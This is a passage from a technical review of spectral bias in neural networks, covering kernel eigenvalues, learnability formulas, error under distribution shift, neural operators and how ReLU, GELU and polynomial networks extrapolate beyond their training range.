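∫ |ĥ(ξ) − ĥ₀(ξ)|² / γ(ξ) dξ,

where ĥ(ξ) is the amplitude of frequency ξ in h, and h₀ is the network's function before training. Because γ is small at high frequencies, dividing by it makes them expensive. No one adds this penalty to the loss. It is a consequence of the different speeds of learning.

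To see why, let h be the trained function, and let g be the difference between h and another function that fits the data. Both functions fit the data, so g is zero at every training point. The other function's penalty equals h's penalty plus g's penalty plus a cross term. Training changes the amplitude at each frequency ξ by γ(ξ) times a sum of waves, one for each training point. The cross term divides this change by γ(ξ), which leaves only the waves, and integrates them against the amplitudes of g. The result is a weighted sum of g's values at the training points, which is zero. The other function's penalty is therefore larger than h's by the penalty for g.

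Suppose the training inputs are whole numbers, and the labels follow a wave that completes one cycle every 10 units. A wave that completes 11 cycles every 10 units has the same values at whole numbers. If γ(ξ) = 1/ξ², the penalty per unit of length is 121 times as large for the fast wave, so a network that starts near zero will learn something close to the slow one. If the fast wave is the true target, the network fits every training point but fails between them. At x = 0.5, for example, the slow wave is at 0.95 and the fast one is at −0.95.

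For a two-layer ReLU network with one input, Zhang and colleagues find that γ is a mixture of 1/ξ² and 1/ξ⁴, in proportions set by the sizes of the initial weights. When 1/ξ² dominates, training minimizes the total squared slope, joining the data points with straight lines. When 1/ξ⁴ dominates, it minimizes the total squared curvature, producing a smooth curve called a cubic spline. They trained networks with 40,000 hidden units from both kinds of initial weights, and each output nearly matched the predicted curve. Two networks can therefore fit the same data equally well but differ between the points because of the sizes of their initial weights, which many users never check.

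*On the exact computation of linear frequency principle dynamics and its generalization* (2020) derives an exact version of the model for general activation functions and any distribution of training data. The derivation still assumes two layers and infinite width. For deeper networks, the model describes the observed order of learning but has no formula for γ.

The starting function h₀ also matters, because the penalty applies only to departures from it. In their 2018 experiments, Xu and colleagues trained two networks on 600 points from a staircase-shaped target. One network's initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.1, so its output was initially flat. The other's had a standard deviation of 10, so its output was jagged. Both fitted the training points, but only the first did well on new points from the same range, because the second kept its initial oscillations between the training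 points.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the average squared error on new data from the training distribution is at most proportional to the target's penalty divided by √n, where n is the number of training points. The bound is useful only for targets with little high-frequency content. Their example of a bad case is the parity function, which multiplies ten inputs of +1 or −1, so that flipping the sign of any input flips the sign of the output. Their network reached 100% accuracy on the training data but 38% on the test data, where guessing would give 50%. This result illustrates the objection of Sterkenburg and colleagues that a preference for simple functions helps only if the target is simple in the same sense.

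### Measurements on image classifiers and language models

In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2022) looked for the effect in modern image classifiers. They extended Rahaman's method to ten classes by shifting some probability from the correct label to the others, by an amount that varies as a wave across the space of images. CIFAR-10 classifiers fitted the lowest-frequency waves almost immediately and did not fit the highest-frequency ones in 250 passes through the data. Wider networks fitted a given wave more readily, so the bias weakens with width.

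The researchers then measured how the classifiers' own outputs varied as one test image was gradually blended into another, usually in 50 to 100 steps. On CIFAR-10, as training went on, the output varied faster between images of different classes and more slowly between images of the same class. The gap between these two rates was larger in more accurate classifiers, whether the accuracy came from a better architecture, more data or longer training. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, variation between classes also rose, but variation within classes fell in some architectures and rose in others.

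Adding high frequencies can make a function smoother in some places. A square wave, for example, is flat except where it jumps between two levels. It is the sum of sin(x), sin(3x)/3, sin(5x)/5 and so on. The first wave alone rises and falls gradually, and each further wave makes the jumps steeper and, on the whole, the levels flatter. A network that fitted these waves in order would show the same pattern as the CIFAR-10 classifiers. If a classifier's target has sharp boundaries and training runs long enough, the classifier will have them too, so spectral bias doesn't imply that a finished classifier is a low-frequency function everywhere.

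Frequency is hard to define for language models because text does not vary smoothly. Their kernels still have eigenvalues, though, and *Spectral Reach* (Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues, 2026) presents a low-compute way to track which ones matter during training. It defines the spectral position as a weighted average of the eigenvalues, each expressed as a share of their total. Each eigenvalue's weight is the share of the current error that lies in its pattern. For losses other than squared error, the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs replaces the error. In the example with two inputs, the eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2 make up 90% and 10% of the total. If the error starts out evenly split between the two patterns, the spectral position starts at 0.5 and falls toward 0.1 as the shared part of the error disappears.

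The team trained models of several sizes with the architecture of Llama 2, Meta's language model. Some learned to continue simple stories and others to predict the next pixel of an image. The spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training, as the theory predicts. It leveled off in smaller models but kept falling in larger ones. The researchers suggest that the larger models also reached a lower loss because they can learn from weak patterns that smaller models cannot pick up.

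The fixed-kernel theory does not fully describe this process. When Nikolaou and colleagues froze all layers except the last at random values, the sum of the eigenvalues stayed constant. When they trained all the layers, the sum grew and made up for a roughly tenfold drop in spectral position, so learning slowed less than the fixed-kernel theory predicts. The growth reflects feature learning, the change in a network's internal representations during training. The spectral position also dropped suddenly at times, which the researchers interpret as the network reorganizing its representations.

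One could forecast from these results that a larger model will learn subtler patterns than a smaller one, at least on tasks like these. Forecasting a particular behavior would also require knowing which patterns in text have small eigenvalues, a question Nikolaou and colleagues leave open.

### What strengthens or weakens the bias

The activation function can strongly affect spectral bias. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) compares ReLU with a "hat" function, a triangular bump. On 2,000 MNIST images with noisy labels, the hat network fitted the high-frequency parts much faster than the ReLU network. Approximation theory gives little reason to expect this difference, because the two kinds of network can represent the same functions on a bounded region with similar numbers of units. Three ReLU units can form one hat, and the rising side of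 a wide hat can replace a ReLU on that region. Smooth activation functions strengthen the bias toward low frequencies. According to Zhang and colleagues, γ falls exponentially with frequency for tanh, but only as a power of frequency for ReLU.

Developers can also change the inputs so that training fits a high frequency sooner. Suppose the input is an angle θ, and the network receives cos(10θ) and sin(10θ) instead of cos(θ) and sin(θ). As θ goes around the circle once, the network's input goes around ten times. The target cos(10θ) is then a frequency-1 function of the new inputs, and by the 1/k² rule, training fits it about 100 times sooner. Such inputs are called Fourier features. With these two alone, the network can't distinguish θ from θ + 36°, so a developer would normally supply several frequencies. The drawback is that the network can also more easily produce high-frequency waves between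 the data points, where the true function may be smooth.

Data can have a similar effect on its own. Rahaman and colleagues found that high frequencies are easier to learn when the inputs lie on a curve or surface with a complicated shape. A plausible reason is that a function can alternate rapidly along a tightly wound curve and still vary slowly across the surrounding space, as when it is high on the left side of a coil and low on the right.

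The density of the training data also affects the speed. Most datasets are clustered, and *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) proves that the bias persists for such data. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020), a follow-up by Basri's group to the work on the circle, derives how the speed depends on density. With one input variable, the time to learn frequency k grows like k²/p, where p is the density of training data in the sparsest region. A region with a hundredth of the data therefore takes 100 times as long to reach the same level of detail. By the time a network has learned frequency 10 where data are plentiful, it has learned only frequency 1 where they are scarce. If the rare inputs later become common, as the herons did in the bird-identification example, users will get the coarser fit more often.

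The choice among common optimizers seems to matter less, since Xu and colleagues saw the same order with all three they tried. In the fixed-kernel theory, the order arises because gradient descent uses one step size for every pattern. Dividing each pattern's step by its eigenvalue would fit them all at the same speed. Adam adjusts the step for each weight, and a pattern usually involves many weights, which may be why it still fits low frequencies first.

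Some iterative methods outside machine learning remove high-frequency errors first. One is the Jacobi method, which solves equations on a grid by repeatedly updating each point from its neighbors. In their 2019 paper, Xu and colleagues solved Poisson's equation with both this method and a neural network, and saw the two reduce errors in opposite orders. They then trained a network briefly and used its output as the starting point for the Jacobi method. With the right switching time, the combination reached a small error faster than either method alone.

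### Slow functions or common patterns?

Low-frequency patterns also tend to be common in real data, so it is hard to tell which property speeds up learning. In the position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) suggest that training may simply favor patterns that occur disproportionately often. Those patterns might happen to be mostly low-frequency, either in nature or because of how people collect data. The paper does not test this possibility.

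The experiments with sine waves are evidence that the prevalence of low frequencies in data doesn't fully explain why networks learn them first. Rahaman's training points were evenly spaced, and every wave ran through all of them, so the slow waves were no more common than the fast ones. In one version, the slow waves also had much smaller amplitudes, and the network still learned them first.

In the kernel theory, learning speed also depends on how common an input is. If an input appears m times in the training set, it contributes m times as much to each step. The k²/p rule suggests that a network would learn frequency 10 in a region with 200 times as much data in half the time it needs to learn frequency 1 in the sparser region. Commonness can therefore outweigh frequency, and a network may learn a smooth rule late if examples of it are rare.

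The evidence from language models doesn't show whether they learn some patterns first because those patterns are simple or because they are common. Biderman and colleagues cite work showing that a model's predictions first follow how often single words or word fragments occur, then pairs, then triples. A pair is simpler than any triple that contains it and at least as common, so this order fits both explanations. A better test would compare a simple but rare rule with a complicated but common one.

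Biderman and colleagues also describe an unexplained pattern in OpenFold, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. OpenFold appears to learn the spatial dimensions one after another, and its early predictions look like flattened versions of its final ones. They leave open whether any existing theory of simplicity bias could have predicted this.

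## Predicting error when the test distribution changes

Training fits patterns with large eigenvalues first, so the remaining error is mostly in patterns with small ones. How much this error matters depends on the test distribution. Kernel theory has a formula for the error on a new distribution, extending an earlier formula for new inputs from the training distribution.

### Fresh inputs from the training distribution

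Suppose a network with a fixed kernel K starts with an output of zero and trains until it fits every example. Its output at x is then a weighted sum of the kernel values K(x, xᵢ), one for each training input, with weights that make the sum fit all the examples. This is kernel regression. In *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020), Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan derived a formula that predicts its error for any kernel and any data distribution.

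Simon, Dickens and DeWeese (2021), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Eigenvalues Accurately Predict Generalization*, give a simple account of what such a network learns. They define the learnability of an eigenfunction as the share of it that the network reproduces, averaged over random training sets. For an eigenvalue λ, the learnability is about

λ / (λ + C),

where C has the same value for every eigenfunction. That value makes the learnabilities add up to n, the number of training examples. As n grows, C falls, and the network picks up each eigenfunction at around the point where C drops below its eigenvalue.

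For inputs on a circle, with an eigenvalue of 1/k² for frequency k, C is about (π/n)², where n is the number of training examples. With ten examples, learnability is 0.91 for frequency 1 and 0.09 for frequency 10. With a hundred examples, frequency 10 also reaches 0.91. So frequency 10 needs 100 times as much training time as frequency 1, but only about 10 times as much data.

The error follows from the learnabilities and from how the target splits over the eigenfunctions. If the target contains an amount aᵢ of eigenfunction i, and Lᵢ is that eigenfunction's learnability, the average prediction misses an amount rᵢ = (1 − Lᵢ)aᵢ. Without noise in the labels, the expected squared error on fresh inputs is

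(r₁² + r₂² + …) / (1 − γ), where γ = (L₁² + L₂² + …) / n.

Dividing by 1 − γ accounts for the variation between training sets. In the circle example γ is about 0.5, so this variation roughly doubles the error. With ten examples, the squared error is about 1.6% of the target's mean square if the target is a wave of frequency 1, and about 165% if the frequency is 10. A network that always output zero would have an error of 100%, so the trained network does worse than that at frequency 10.

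Every kernel has such failures. Suppose there are M possible inputs, and a model memorizes its n examples and outputs zero everywhere else. Its learnability is n/M for every function, so its learnabilities add up to n over a complete set of M orthogonal functions (functions whose pairwise products average zero). Simon and colleagues prove that this sum is n for any kernel. A kernel can therefore do better than memorization on some functions only by doing worse on others. The parity network that scored 38% where guessing would give 50% looks like an example of this.

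Simon and colleagues compared their predictions with trained ReLU networks on three kinds of input, including points on a circle, where the target functions included cos(2θ) and cos(7θ). The predictions matched closely, even for networks only 20 units wide.

These formulas describe the end of training, while *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (Bowman and Montúfar, 2022) describes how error shrinks during training. Earlier proofs had mostly tracked errors at the training inputs. The paper shows that each pattern in the error over the whole input distribution also shrinks at a rate determined by its eigenvalue. Its theorem covers deep networks with fully connected, convolutional or residual layers and smooth activation functions, so it does not apply to ReLU networks. The width has to grow only in proportion to the number of training examples, while typical proofs of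 this kind require much faster growth.

"Outside the training set" in the paper's title means new inputs from the training distribution, so the theorem doesn't cover a change in distribution. The theorem also holds only up to a stopping time, because the bound on the gap between the network and the idealized kernel loosens as training continues. For a given accuracy, doubling the stopping time requires about 4 times as many examples and a network about 16 times as wide.

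### The overlap matrix

A trained network's error at an input x is a sum of eigenfunctions, c₁φ₁(x) + c₂φ₂(x) + …, where cᵢ is the leftover error in pattern i. Squaring this sum and averaging it over the test inputs gives

the sum over all i and j of cᵢ cⱼ Oᵢⱼ, where Oᵢⱼ is the average of φᵢ(x)φⱼ(x) over the test inputs.

The numbers Oᵢⱼ form the overlap matrix, which Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*. Eigenfunctions are scaled so that the square of each averages 1 over the training distribution, and the product of any two different ones averages 0. If the test distribution is the same, the overlap matrix is therefore the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the error is c₁² + c₂² + ….

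Suppose there are two patterns, with leftover errors of 0.1 and 0.5. Without a shift, the total squared error is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26. If the new test data weight the patterns by 0.5 and 3, with no cross terms, the total becomes 0.5 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.25 = 0.755. The error nearly triples, although neither the network nor the target has changed. For a weight to reach 3, some inputs must have become at least three times as common. If the weights were 3 and 0.5 instead, the error would fall to 0.155. A shift lowers the error when it gives more weight to patterns the network has already learned.

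Cross terms matter when two patterns overlap on the test data. Suppose the training inputs cover a circle evenly and the two patterns are √2 cos θ and √2 cos 2θ. If all the test inputs lie close to θ = 0, both patterns are near √2 there, and every entry of the overlap matrix is about 2. Leftover errors of 0.1 and 0.5 then give a squared error of about 0.72. If one of them is negative, they partly cancel, and the squared error is about 0.32. A forecast based only on the size of each leftover error would miss this difference.

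The calculation so far is exact for any one network whose leftover errors are known. To forecast the error before training, Canatar and colleagues averaged over all training sets of a given size. Their result can be rearranged as

Σ rᵢ rⱼ Oᵢⱼ + (Σ rᵢ² + s²) · γ′ / (1 − γ), where γ′ = (O₁₁L₁² + O₂₂L₂² + …) / n,

and s² is the variance of the noise in the labels. The first term is the error of the average prediction. The second is the variation between training sets, and it grows when the test data give more weight to well-learned patterns, since these are the patterns through which label noise enters the predictions. With noisy labels, a shift toward familiar patterns can therefore raise the error after all.

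Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 1,000 MNIST images of eights and nines. They kept the training distribution uniform and used gradient descent to find the test distribution with the lowest predicted error, then reversed the search to find a harmful one. In both cases, the predicted errors closely matched those of kernel regression and of trained ReLU networks with 2,000 units per layer. The formula thus worked for networks of ordinary size, but this was the mildest kind of shift, because every test image had also been available for training and only the images' probabilities changed.

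They also kept the test distribution uniform and searched for the best distribution from which to draw 30 training examples. The resulting distribution gave more weight to typical images near the center of their class, and training on samples from it beat uniform sampling. The advantage depended on the size of the training set, and a distribution that was best for a small set could be worse than others for a larger one.

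In linear regression, if each input direction varies independently in both the training and test distributions, a direction's entry in the overlap matrix is its test variance divided by its training variance. The entry therefore grows without limit as the training variance approaches zero. If the training inputs do not vary at all in some direction, they provide no information about the target's slope in that direction, and more data from the same distribution cannot remove the resulting error.

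When data are scarce, training on inputs that vary in fewer directions can lower test error. In one experiment by Canatar and colleagues, the target depended on 60 directions but mostly on the first 40. With fewer than 60 examples, training inputs that varied only in those 40 directions gave a lower error than inputs that varied in all 60, because the learner had fewer slopes to estimate. With more examples, inputs that varied in all 60 gave the lower error.

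### Eigenfunctions from idealized data

The formulas require the eigenfunctions of the kernel on the real data distribution. These take a lot of computation to find for a large dataset, and the true distribution of photographs or text is unknown. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) explores using simpler properties of the data instead. *Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data* (Lavie and Ringel, 2024) uses the eigenfunctions of an idealized distribution, such as inputs spread evenly over a sphere, whose symmetry makes them easy to find.

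A network still trains on the real data, but Lavie and Ringel measure on the idealized distribution how much of an eigenfunction φ it reproduces. This cross-dataset learnability is at most

(nλ / σ²) · √(A · B) / |D|.

Here λ is the eigenvalue of φ on the idealized distribution, and σ² is the strength of a penalty on complicated functions. A and B are the average squares of φ and of the target on the training data, and D is the average of their product on the idealized distribution. Of these quantities, only A and B depend on the training data. If the target is φ itself and its average square is about the same on the training data as on the idealized distribution, the last factor is about 1, so the network needs at least about σ²/λ examples to learn it. The idealized distribution can be any distribution whose support includes all the training inputs.

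Lavie and Ringel tested this on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images. They compressed each image to 18 numbers, scaled these to lie on a sphere, and used kernel regression to learn random polynomials of degree 1, 2 and 4. On all three datasets, the regression learned the polynomials in order of degree, and in most cases the bound estimated well how many examples it needed for each. The bound is informative only around the start of learning, because with many examples it rises above 1 and no longer rules anything out.

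The aim was to predict performance on the real data, with the idealized distribution used only for measurement. The same measurement can also expose a rule that works only on the training data. Suppose a network must learn the parity, or product, of an even number of inputs, each +1 or −1, but the inputs within each training example all have the same sign. The product is then always 1, so a network that always outputs 1 is perfect on such data. Its cross-dataset learnability for parity, measured on evenly distributed inputs, is zero.

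Lavie and Ringel also applied the bound to a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, in the fixed-kernel limit. The task was to copy the preceding token (a word or word fragment) at each position. The number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to the context length times the vocabulary size, which is about half a billion for a context of 8,192 tokens and a vocabulary of 65,536. They compare this with an earlier finding that language models learn a related copying skill after about a billion tokens of training. The comparison is loose, because an example in the bound is a whole sequence and real transformers do not keep a fixed kernel. But the bound suggests why such a simple operation could take so much data.

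### New frequencies in physics models

A neural operator is a network that maps one function to another, for example the shape of a wave now to its shape a second later. Physicists and engineers use neural operators as fast substitutes for numerical simulation. The input function has frequencies of its own, which are different from the frequencies in spectral bias, so a shift can consist of input frequencies that were absent from the training data.

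Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, studied Poisson's equation, which gives, for instance, the voltage that a distribution of electric charge produces. To solve it exactly, one splits the input into waves and divides each wave's amplitude by a number λ, which grows with the square of the frequency. Dong and Cheng's model learns a multiplier h(λ) that should equal 1/λ. If fᵢ is the amplitude of wave i in the input, the squared error in the slopes of the solution is the sum over all waves of

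λᵢ (1/λᵢ − h(λᵢ))² fᵢ².

The first two factors depend on the trained model, and fᵢ² depends on the input. The kernel formula divides the same way, and fᵢ² corresponds to its test weights. There are no cross terms because the model handles each wave separately.

The model was trained on inputs with frequencies up to 12. For new inputs of the same kind, a predictor based on the model's average mismatch in this band and the size of the input had a correlation of 0.980 with the actual error. When the test inputs also included frequencies up to 28, that correlation fell to 0.314, while the size of the out-of-band part, called the tail, had a correlation of 0.940 with the error. Combining the two predictors barely improved on the tail alone. Most of the variation in error came from the added frequencies, where no training input had tested the multiplier.

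In another experiment, all the test inputs stayed within the training band, but some had most of their energy at low frequencies and others at high ones. Relative to the size of the input, the error averaged 0.069 for low-frequency inputs, 0.177 for ordinary ones and 0.194 for high-frequency ones. Dong and Cheng weighted the mismatch at each frequency by the input's own spectrum, and this weighted mismatch had a correlation of 1.000 with the error. The correlation is perfect because, for in-band inputs, the predictor is the error formula itself. Computing the predictor also requires knowing that the right multiplier is 1/λ, which is enough to solve the equation without a network. The result for the tail is more informative because the size of the tail contains no information about the model's mistakes.

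Xie and Luo (2026), in *Frequency Bias and OOD Generalization in Neural Operators*, tested whether a model with room for more frequencies copes better with new ones. They studied waves travelling through a material where their speed varies from place to place. Their model was a Fourier neural operator, which processes a fixed number of low-frequency components in each layer and discards the rest from that step. They trained versions that kept 8, 16 and 32 components and tested them on starting shapes with higher frequencies than any in training.

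| Waves kept | Error, familiar frequencies | Error, unseen frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.21 | 1.30 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 1.36 |
| 32 | 0.24 | 1.47 |

The errors are relative to the size of the true solution, so a model that always output zero would have an error of exactly 1. All three versions had larger errors than that at unseen frequencies, and the extra capacity made the error somewhat larger. Xie and Luo attribute the increase to the additional weights, which the data do not constrain at high frequencies. These weights resemble the ReLU unit that switches on beyond the last training input, because no training example determines that unit's effect there.

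The error spread beyond the new frequencies to the middle and high ones. Cross terms are a likely reason. When the wave speed varies, waves of different frequencies exchange energy as they travel, so an error in one affects others. A model that treats each wave separately, as Dong and Cheng's does, could not solve this equation.

DeepONet, a different architecture, builds its output from learned basis functions and has no fixed cutoff. It was less accurate on frequencies seen in training, but its error rose less sharply on unseen ones. The preferred architecture can therefore change when the inputs shift. Xie and Luo report only one random seed, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

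They also tested a shift in the smoothness of the material. The Fourier operator's error was about 0.06 on the shifted data, compared with about 0.20 on the ordinary test set, so a mismatch between training and test data again lowered the error.

### Where the formulas stop

The overlap matrix depends on the test distribution, which developers often don't know when they train a network. Canatar and colleagues list this first among the limits of their theory. An unlabeled sample of the new inputs would be enough to estimate the matrix. Without such a sample, a developer could calculate the error for several plausible test distributions and plan for the highest.

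The formula also assumes covariate shift, which means that the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same. Zhao warns that the most common mistake is to name a type of shift without checking whether its assumption about what stays the same is plausible. If a hospital's patients and its definition of a disease both change, for example, the overlap matrix accounts only for the change in patients.

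The formula is of little use in regions where the training density is zero. The kernel still produces a prediction there, since K(x, xᵢ) has a value for any x. But the amounts aᵢ come from the target's values on the training support, so the formula gives the same forecast for any two targets that agree on that support, as in the two worlds of Zhao's proof.

Under stronger assumptions about the target, data from one region can carry information about others. *Into the danger zone* (2026) considers holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that a power series describes them around every point. If two such functions agree on a small interval, they agree everywhere on a connected domain. The paper proves rates at which the error outside the training distribution falls. These rates depend on how regular the target is and on the support of the test distribution, but not on how the test inputs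 are spread within that support. The guarantee does not cover targets with a kink or a jump.

Canatar and colleagues note that they derive their theory with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. This is a minor concern in practice because the theory agrees with experiments. The theory describes neural networks only while their kernels stay fixed, which is a more serious limit.

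### When the kernel changes during training

Kernels that treat all directions of the input alike need very many examples to learn some simple targets. Lavie and Ringel note that, for evenly spread data, the number of examples a fully connected network's kernel needs grows like the number of input variables raised to the degree of the target. A quadratic function of 100 variables therefore takes on the order of 100² = 10,000 examples, even if only one of the variables matters. A network that learns to ignore the other 99 could learn the function from far fewer.

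Feature learning of this sort changes the predicted error under a shift, because it changes the kernel's eigenfunctions and therefore the overlap matrix. If the network has learned to ignore an input, a shift in that input does no harm, though the original kernel might predict a large error. The error can also be larger than the original kernel predicts if the network has come to rely on an input that is informative only in the training data. Researchers disagree about whether feature learning explains good generalization, and *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) argues that the two are separate in high-capacity networks.

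One way to include feature learning is to track how the kernel changes during training. In a single step of gradient descent, the output at x changes by a sum of errors times kernel values, even if the kernel is different at the next step. In 2020, Pedro Domingos added up these changes and showed that the final output is the starting output plus a contribution from each training example, weighted by the kernel throughout training. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended this result to training on random batches and to common optimizers, including Adam.

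Guo and colleagues trace the error that remains after training to the kernel's null space, the patterns whose eigenvalue is zero. To detect such patterns in new data, they compare the gradients ∇f(x) at training and test inputs. If no combination of training gradients can reproduce a test gradient, the training examples have no influence on part of the network's behavior at that input. In small experiments, such gaps flagged failures to extrapolate. This comparison can warn of failures in a trained network, but it can't predict beforehand how the kernel will change, so it doesn't replace the fixed-kernel theory's forecast from the architecture and data.

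Another approach, used in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026), is to keep the fixed kernel and check whether its predictions carry over to networks that learn features. In-context learning means inferring a task from examples in the input. In this paper, a task is a list of d numbers, β. Each input contains several example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ is β · xᵢ plus noise, and a final x for which the model must predict y. The model is trained on a limited set of tasks and tested on new ones.

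A model reaches the lowest possible training error by memorizing, which means working out which training task fits the examples and applying it. This fails on new tasks. Turnbull and Simon's theory predicts that a kernel learns something more general before it memorizes. At first it applies the average training task to every input. With more data, it learns a degree-three term, the sum of yᵢ(xᵢ · x) over the example pairs. Averaging yᵢxᵢ over many examples gives a multiple of β for any task, so this term also works on tasks absent from training. With still more data, the kernel learns higher-degree terms, which pull its answer toward the nearest training task.

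The error on new tasks should therefore fall and later rise, while the error on the training tasks keeps falling. With 16 training tasks, kernel regression matched the predicted errors up to 50,000 training inputs, the largest number tested. To reach the later rise, Turnbull and Simon used networks that do not learn features. The networks' error on new tasks began to rise after roughly 10 million training inputs. Their error on the training tasks fell steadily throughout, so monitoring only those tasks would have missed the rise.

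The terms responsible for memorization depend on how far the set of training tasks departs from a Gaussian distribution. The theory therefore predicts that choosing the tasks well can delay memorization, even if their number stays the same. With three-dimensional tasks, a network without feature learning generalized almost perfectly after training on only four carefully chosen ones, and it had not begun to memorize after a billion training inputs.

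Turnbull and Simon then trained 12-layer transformers, which do learn features, on sets of 256 tasks. The sets differed mainly in their fourth-order departure from a Gaussian, a statistic related to how often extreme values occur. All the transformers first learned to handle new tasks. The one trained on an ordinary set then began to memorize. One trained on a set with 30% of the usual departure began to memorize later, and one trained on a set with no fourth-order departure kept generalizing for the whole run. The fixed-kernel theory therefore predicted the order in which these transformers would stop handling new tasks well, but not how many training steps that would take. All the tasks were linear, and Turnbull and Simon leave open how the theory would apply to natural language.

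## What networks output beyond the range of their training data

Kernel theory can't predict a network's error outside the range of its training data, but it can predict the shape of the output. A ReLU network's output soon becomes a straight line as inputs move beyond that range, whatever the target function.

### Straight lines away from the origin

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied two-layer ReLU networks in the kernel regime, where the network is very wide and its kernel stays fixed. (A different Xu led the group that named the frequency principle.) They proved that as t grows and the input tv moves away from the origin in a direction v, the slope of the output along this ray approaches a constant that depends on v and the training data. The gap between the slope and this constant shrinks at least as fast as 1/t.

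The rate comes from where the hidden units switch on or off. On the ray, a unit with weights a and constant b receives t(a·v) + b, so it switches at t = −b/(a·v). It can switch beyond distance t only if |a·v| < |b|/t. With random initial weights, the share of units that meet this condition is roughly proportional to 1/t. The output of every other unit is linear beyond that distance.

A ReLU network's last bend could lie very far from the data. In experiments, however, the networks' outputs straightened out almost as soon as the inputs left the training range. Xu and colleagues trained networks of various depths and widths on curved targets and fitted straight lines to the networks' outputs outside that range. The lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

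Suppose a network learns x² from inputs between −1 and 1. At x = 1, the target has a value of 1 and a slope of 2. If the network continues at that slope, its output is 2x − 1, which gives 5 at x = 3, where the true value is 9, and 19 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. These outputs are approximate, because the network may not match the target's slope exactly at the edge and a few units still switch beyond it. The relative error grows from 44% at x = 3 to 81% at x = 10 and approaches 100% as x increases.

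In the experiments, ReLU networks also failed to extrapolate sums of cosines and of square roots. With suitable training settings, they succeeded on the sum of the inputs' absolute values. That function has corners, but it is linear along every ray from the origin.

### When a linear target is learned everywhere

A network can extrapolate even a linear target incorrectly if its training data don't surround the origin. Xu and colleagues proved that it is enough for the support of the data to contain a connected set with a point in every direction from the origin, such as a small cube centered there. Under this condition, a two-layer ReLU network in the kernel regime converges to the linear target at every input, however distant, as the number of examples grows.

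Linear regression needs much less training data. With d inputs and no constant term, d examples in independent directions determine the whole function. A ReLU network needs more because it can bend at the origin. For example, it can represent both 2x and 2|x|, which agree on all positive inputs.

When the target is linear, 2d training examples are enough to make the network's output linear, provided they consist of one point along each of d perpendicular directions and the opposite of each point. Suppose the network has no bias terms. Its output is a weighted sum of kernel values K(x, p), one for each training point p. A linear target gives p and −p opposite labels, so by symmetry they get opposite weights, and together they contribute a multiple of K(x, p) − K(x, −p). Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the bends in the two kernel values cancel, leaving a multiple of x·p, which is linear in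 x.

When Xu and colleagues held one input constant during training, or allowed some inputs to take only one sign, the error outside the training range was much larger. They suggest that the same problem arises in image collections where camels appear only in deserts, because these collections lack some combinations of features.

### How activation functions and architecture change the continuation

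In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained three networks to fit x² between −3 and 3. The networks each had one layer of 64 hidden units and differed only in their activation function. All three fitted the target almost exactly within the training range and departed from it just outside. The ReLU network's output continued in straight lines. The sigmoid network's output kept rising past 9, the highest value in the training range, because its units saturate at different distances. It leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

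The third network used GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that is common in transformers. A GELU unit approaches a straight line in one direction and zero in the other, and the sign of its input weight determines which is which. This network had 34 units with positive input weights and 30 with negative ones, so some units kept growing in each direction. Far from the data, its slopes were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, close to the target's slopes of 6 and −6 at the edges of the training range. At x = 200, the network returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. Of 15 GELU networks of various widths, 14 grew without limit on both sides. The other ended training with only positive input weights and flattened out on the left.

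Networks extrapolate well when the activation function resembles the target function. Xu and colleagues found that a tanh network can continue a tanh curve if the training range is wide enough. A two-layer network whose units square their input can continue a quadratic function, but a four-layer one can't, because repeated squaring produces polynomials of higher degree.

Multiplication also lets a network continue along a curve. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) studies polynomial networks, in which each layer multiplies its units' outputs by those of the previous layer. It proves that, in the kernel regime, such a network with N layers continues along any ray as a polynomial of degree at most N. It also extends the linear result to fully connected ReLU networks with more than two layers.

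Both results arise because the units in these networks add no constants, so doubling the input doubles the output of an ordinary ReLU network and multiplies the output of a polynomial network by 2^N. A two-layer polynomial network that has learned x² between −1 and 1 is also correct at x = 10. But such a network can't fit the line y = x even within the training range, because its output has to quadruple whenever x doubles.

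With several inputs, the data must also capture how the inputs interact. Wu and colleagues state that one pair of opposite points on each axis is enough for any quadratic target. This fails for x₁x₂, which is zero at all of those points, because kernel regression on labels that are all zero gives zero everywhere.

A designer can also build the nonlinear part of a computation into the architecture. A graph network operates on nodes joined by edges, such as towns joined by roads. It updates each node by applying a small ordinary network to each of its neighbors and combining the results. Suppose the task is to find the shortest route to each town from a fixed starting point. A standard algorithm repeatedly updates each town's distance from the start by adding each neighbor's distance to the length of the connecting road and taking the smallest sum. If the graph network combines results by taking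 the minimum, the small network only has to learn the addition, which is linear, whereas if it combines them by summing, the small network has to help reproduce the minimum, which is nonlinear.

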